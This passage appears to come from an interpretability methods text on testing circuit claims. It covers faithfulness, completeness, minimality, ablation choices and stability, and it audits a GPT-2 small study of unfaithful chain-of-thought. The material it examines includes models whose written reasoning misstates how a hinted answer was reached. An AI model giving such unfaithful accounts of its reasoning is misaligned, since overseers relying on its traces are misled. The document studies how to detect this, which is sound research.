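The unit's value is zero for all four vectors. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value is now 0.5, which is enough to make the network choose class A. The intervention gives the intended result through a unit that is never active for real members of class A. Cox and colleagues also used a difference between averages in their steering experiments, multiplied by up to 20.

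An out-of-range activation can bias the result either way. It might change the answer through an unusual route and make the trace look more connected, or later heads might fail to respond to the distorted vector and make the trace look less connected. An effect can also appear only in prompts the researcher didn't test. The warning signs are patched vectors far from natural ones, units that are active only during the intervention, and an effect that disappears when the researcher moves the vector back into the natural range.

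Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched vectors depart from natural ones and testing them in varied contexts. They also add a penalty during training that pulls patched vectors towards the average of natural vectors with the intended values. In a Llama-based model, the penalty reduced the departure without lowering the patches' success rate. They caution that a smaller departure reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. Some large departures are harmless because they are in directions that don't affect later layers.

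For a reasoning trace, a whole vector from a closely matched run is safer than a scaled or learned direction, because the model did produce that vector, though with different text. It would also help to measure how close the activations in the frozen-attention runs stay to those GPT-OSS-20B produces on unedited sums. If they stay close, the 73.3% would be much better evidence of how the model normally uses the written step.

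## Testing a circuit claim before accepting it

Suppose a search has found 30 attention heads that seem to carry a professor's hint to the answer without using the reasoning trace. The researcher chose each head based on the effect of patching it alone, and any of those patches could have triggered self-repair or a dormant pathway. The next step is to test the 30 heads together.

### Circuit faithfulness

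The usual starting point is to leave the 30 heads alone, replace the activations of everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, score this as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. Suppose the full model favours the hinted option by 3.0. With everything replaced by activations from a prompt with a different hint, the difference is −1.0, and with only the 30 heads intact it is 2.4. Then

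$$f = \frac{2.4 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.85$$

A score near 0 is an obvious failure. A score of 1.4 is also a failure, because the circuit favours the hinted option more strongly than the model does. The researcher has probably left out heads that normally suppress that option.

To compare methods, Mueller and colleagues measure how far the score is from 1 at ten circuit sizes and average the distances, weighting each by the range of sizes it covers. Random circuits average about 0.7, and the best methods mostly average less than 0.1. However, large circuits dominate this average. A method whose circuits failed completely at sizes up to 2% of the model's connections and worked perfectly from 5% would still average about 0.03. Edge attribution patching got the same average on the names task in GPT-2 small, where Hanna and colleagues found its small circuits levelled off at a circuit faithfulness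 of 0.6. A method's good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence for any particular small circuit.

The test should also keep only what the researcher claims is in the circuit. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

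### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can reproduce the model's answer and still leave out another route that would have been sufficient. To test for completeness, the researcher removes the 30 heads and checks whether the rest of the model still gives the hinted answer. If it does, either the circuit is incomplete or backup heads have taken over. This test is essential for any claim that the model's answer doesn't depend on its trace, because high faithfulness for a circuit that bypasses the trace doesn't rule out a second route through the trace.

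Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. The circuit fails this test if the researcher can remove several of the 30 heads and the score hardly changes.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
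- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores across prompts.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Two circuits that programmers had built into small models passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The well-known GPT-2 small circuits for the names task and the Greater-Than task (choosing an end year later than the start year) failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the names circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little loss.

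The equivalence test is a strange standard because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the researchers detected no violation, and violations are easier to miss with few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the tests miss real violations.

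Removing a circuit can also give odd results. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, replacing only those in the names circuit changed the model's behaviour more than replacing those in the entire model. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. One possible reason for the odd result is that removing only the circuit leaves other heads that make the right name less likely. The size of the change is therefore a poor measure of how complete a circuit is.

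### Random components of equal number

Removing any 30 heads does some harm, and keeping any 30 may preserve some of the behaviour. The researcher should draw many random sets of 30 heads from the same layers and run the same tests on them. If the results for the chosen heads fall within the range of the random sets, the search has done no better than random selection.

Shi and colleagues found that the names and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful to the model than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Random circuits are worth testing against, but they are easy to beat. If a task needs 20 particular connections, a random 90% of the model will include all 20 only about 12% of the time.

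A tougher control is to search for a circuit for a task the model never learned. Some researchers train transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, because pruning such a model (deleting everything a task doesn't need) leaves circuits small enough for people to read. In a replication of this work, about 10 nodes were enough to choose between "he" and "she" after a name. The researcher then pruned the same kind of model for a nonsense rule, with "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. About 30 nodes followed this rule with more than 95% accuracy. It is reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger, but pruning still produced a circuit for a behaviour the model had not learned.

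The readable circuits for real tasks also showed some steps that the full model doesn't take. In the full model, one head found the name by attending strongly to it. The pruned circuit kept this head but spread its attention evenly over all the words, which worked only because the remaining nodes responded to little except names. Another node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

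Part of the problem is that the pruning procedure rewards any small set of nodes that gives the right output. The model's final normalisation step rescales its activations, so it can amplify the weak signal from a few nodes when the rest are removed. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, but improved their behaviour on new prompts in only one of two models. Another suggestion is to ablate different random subsets of the excluded nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one particular combination of deletions.

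### Held-out prompts and tasks

The same replication shows why a circuit should be tested on prompts that differ in kind from those used to find it. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender, and testing it on new man-woman pairs would not have exposed this. On prompts with two men or two women, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

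For a hinted question, the researcher should test the circuit on new questions, new wordings and other sources of the hint. A circuit that works only when the hint comes from a Stanford professor may still be real, but the claim should be limited to that case. The researcher should also test unrelated tasks. If removing the 30 heads also ruins plain sums, as Dura and colleagues found with theirs, the heads have a more general function.

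A circuit can transfer poorly because it barely worked to begin with, so poor transfer doesn't always mean that a model uses several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores on variants of the names task for circuits found in GPT-2 with edge attribution patching. A circuit found on two-person sentences scored −0.62 on three-person sentences, but it scored only 0.07 on two-person sentences. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored higher on the plain two-person sentences, at 0.33.

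Two circuits can also look different but do the same thing. Makou and colleagues asked five models to copy an earlier sequence, using common words in some prompts and rare ones in others. The connections in the 75 circuits they found varied with how common the words were. But the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two separate rules, and their method correctly detected the difference.

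A researcher comparing faithful and unfaithful traces may find one circuit on traces that carry a hint's effect and a different one on traces that don't, and conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for unfaithful reasoning. Before accepting that conclusion, the researcher should run each circuit on the other group of traces. If both circuits work equally well on both groups, the difference between them probably comes from the circuit search.

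### A second metric and ablation method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the names circuit in GPT-2 small, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Using resampled activations instead of average ones lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

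A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model and 3.0 for the circuit on one prompt, and 0.1 and 1.0 on another, the circuit's average divided by the model's is 2.0 / 2.05, or 98%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on single prompts, so the names circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

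The choice of ablation arguably defines part of the task. In a tiny model with a known program, one connection carried only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needed this connection under zero ablation but not under resampling, which leaves the position information intact because positions are the same in every prompt. On the hinted question, a circuit tested with zero ablation would have to determine both that the answer should be a letter and which letter it is.

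In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output distribution matched the full model's, then checked the circuits' answers on new prompts. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the better-scoring circuit gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They attribute this to replacing activations, which gives the circuit inputs it wouldn't normally receive.

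Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the check on new prompts also ran the circuits with resampled activations. Some of the disagreement must come from using two different metrics and only 100 prompts for each. Changing the ablation gives a more worrying result. Geng and colleagues edited the Greater-Than circuit to make many others of the same size. Scores based on zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 4.4% under resampling. The circuits wrongly ranked higher were right 25.5 percentage points less often. Restoring selected activations from the intact model reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings chosen for the test.

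A sensible minimum is to report both logit differences and the share of matching answers, under both resample ablation and mean ablation. The claim fails if its conclusion depends on the choice of metric or ablation. If only the exact score changes, the researcher can report the range.

### Repeated runs

A search can also give a different circuit each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from each of their datasets and repeated the search on every one. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

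$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average was 0.56, the score two circuits of 100 connections each would get if they shared 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is at least 0.8 over at least 100 samples. A score of 0.8 corresponds to about 89 shared connections out of 100.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself, since a connection's effect differs between prompts even with exact patching. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often close to half its average. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Search settings also affect which circuit is found. For the Greater-Than task in a small Llama model, two versions of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 connections with a Jaccard index of 0.086, or three shared connections. Both circuits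 disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts.

That is a striking example of instability, but the paper's results for two other tasks are weaker evidence. In those tasks, the same comparison of settings produced circuits that disagreed with the full Llama model on roughly 70–80% of prompts. These circuits had already failed the most basic test, matching the full model, so their disagreement with one another isn't surprising.

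Exact patching can give less faithful circuits than gradient approximations. On the names task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its circuits were much further from the model's behaviour, with an average distance of 0.49 against 0.15 or less. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had to use fewer examples for the exact method, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are missing. In *Failure by Interference*, by contrast, only exact patching gave adequate circuits. Even then, the circuit for predicting three closing parentheses in GPT-2 small needed 1,264 combinations of a head and a token position, an average of nearly nine positions per head, plus every MLP layer, to reach a score of 0.90. A circuit this large can pass the first test but do little to narrow down which parts of the model produce the behaviour.

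*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that merging several search methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, combines reruns on resampled data and comparisons with equal-size random circuits in one evaluation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to find circuits that are guaranteed to remain stable when the dataset changes. However, a biased search can produce the same error every time, so stability alone is not enough to support a circuit claim.

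### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More data may never single out one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR, tested them by swapping internal values, and found that both matched the network perfectly.

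As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this size comparison had exactly one interpretation. Training one network on several functions reduced the number.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so many circuits can get all of them right. A language task should rule out more circuits, but circuit studies often test only whether a model prefers one of two tokens, which is also a weak constraint. Méloux and colleagues also judged each circuit only by its output, and a completeness test would presumably have eliminated some of the 85 circuits.

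Researchers can test the surviving explanations on a prompt for which they predict different outputs. Suppose one researcher thinks a head copies the professor's letter and another thinks it copies the letter the trace supports. They can't settle this with a prompt where the professor and the trace both favour B, but the head's output should show who is right if the professor endorses B and the trace supports C.

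### Auditing a claim about GPT-2 small

In January 2026, Victor Ashioya reported a map of unfaithful reasoning in GPT-2 small, from a five-week project for the training organisation BlueDot. Ashioya writes that the work has "proven" that unfaithfulness is localised. According to Ashioya, seven components use the written reasoning, including head 1 in layer 0 (L0H1), with a score of +0.54, and the layer-0 MLP (+4.3). Ashioya lists L7H6 (−0.33), the layer-10 MLP (−0.64) and 35 other heads as bypassing it.

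Patching a small, well-studied model is a reasonable five-week project, and Ashioya presents the map as a first phase, to be followed by a detector and tests on logic puzzles. The summary doesn't report the prompts, the units of the scores or any controls, though the project may have included them.

It isn't clear that GPT-2 small can reason in text. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, which asked for answers without worked steps, it got 0% of additions right, 10% of subtractions and 6% of multiple-choice questions whose answers were in the prompt. They note that a model should generally be able to do a task before anyone studies how it does it. GPT-2 small might still copy a result from someone else's trace. L9H9, which Ashioya lists as faithful, is one of the three main heads that copy the right name in the names task, so it may just be copying here too. If the model can't use a correct trace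 to reach a better answer, it fails to follow the steps because it lacks the ability, not because it takes a shortcut.

The negative scores don't identify a bypass either. A bypass head should score near zero when only the trace changes, and a negative score may just mean that the head normally suppresses the right answer. *Failure by Interference* also lists L7H6 among the heads that promote the right token when a line of code needs four closing parentheses. This doesn't show what the head does in a reasoning trace, but it is a reason to test L7H6 on unrelated tasks before calling it a reasoning shortcut.

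The layer-0 MLP would probably score high on almost any task. It processes each token before the model has done much else, and its output is available to every later layer. If two prompts differ in one word, patching this layer at that word is nearly the same as changing the word. Hanna and colleagues found that the connection from the token vectors into this MLP was essential for a faithful circuit even on subject–verb agreement. The size of the score, +4.3, is also puzzling. If it is a share of the gap between two runs, the patch had an effect more than four times the size of the gap, which usually means that the gap was tiny. If it is in logits, it exceeds the model's entire average preference for the right name in the names task (3.56).

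The 37 components include 36 of the model's 144 heads, a quarter of the total, so it isn't clear that the effect is localised. The number alone doesn't rule that out, since the names circuit has 26 heads, but Wang and colleagues assigned roles to those heads and tested them together. Noise alone would give about half of all heads a negative score, so a list of negative heads depends heavily on the cut-off. To establish localisation, Ashioya would need to show that these 37 components account for most of the effect.

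A few controls would go a long way:

1. Measure accuracy with and without a correct trace, and check whether the answer changes when the trace does.
2. Run the trace and question swaps on each component.
3. Score the same components on the names task and on subject–verb agreement.
4. Choose the components on half of the prompts, remove them together on the other half, and compare the result with random sets from the same layers.

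If the 37 components implement the shortcut, the model's answers should follow the written reasoning more often without them. If the answers only get worse, the components were doing something more general.

The planned detector wouldn't be enough to confirm a circuit claim, because activations can predict unfaithful answers without causing them. Ashioya also proposes "circuit breakers" that would force a model to use its reasoning pathways, but *Failure by Interference* gives a reason to be cautious about them. Strengthening ten chosen heads in GPT-2 Medium raised its accuracy on four closing parentheses from 0% to about 100%. When the researchers also strengthened five heads that patching had identified as important at earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4%.

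### A scale of claims

Researchers often use the word "circuit" for very different findings. The table orders these claims from least to most evidence required, and each claim also requires the evidence listed above it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This layer matters on these prompts | Patching it changes the answer more than random or unrelated activations do |
| These heads matter for this task | The effect holds on new prompts and with a second ablation method, and exceeds that of random heads from the same layers |
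| These heads read the trace, or bypass it | Separate swaps of the trace and the question, with the attention or activations at trace positions controlled |
| These heads and connections are a circuit for the answer | High circuit faithfulness, little of the behaviour left after removal, few dispensable parts, and similar circuits on repeated runs |
| The answer bypasses the trace through this circuit | The circuit gives the answer with uninformative activations at the trace positions, changing the trace has little effect, and matched cases that depend on the trace give the opposite result |
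| This circuit produces unfaithful reasoning | Changing the circuit also changes the misleading account in the trace, across several kinds of hint and without general damage |

The claim that a circuit produces unfaithful reasoning also needs evidence about how the model produced the trace. A circuit that carries the professor's choice to the answer explains why the model chose B, but other components may have led the model to write that B follows from the laws of chemistry.

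Ashioya's scores could support the claim that certain layers matter on the prompts tested, if unrelated activations have a smaller effect. Concluding that 37 components bypass the model's reasoning would require most of the other evidence in the table.
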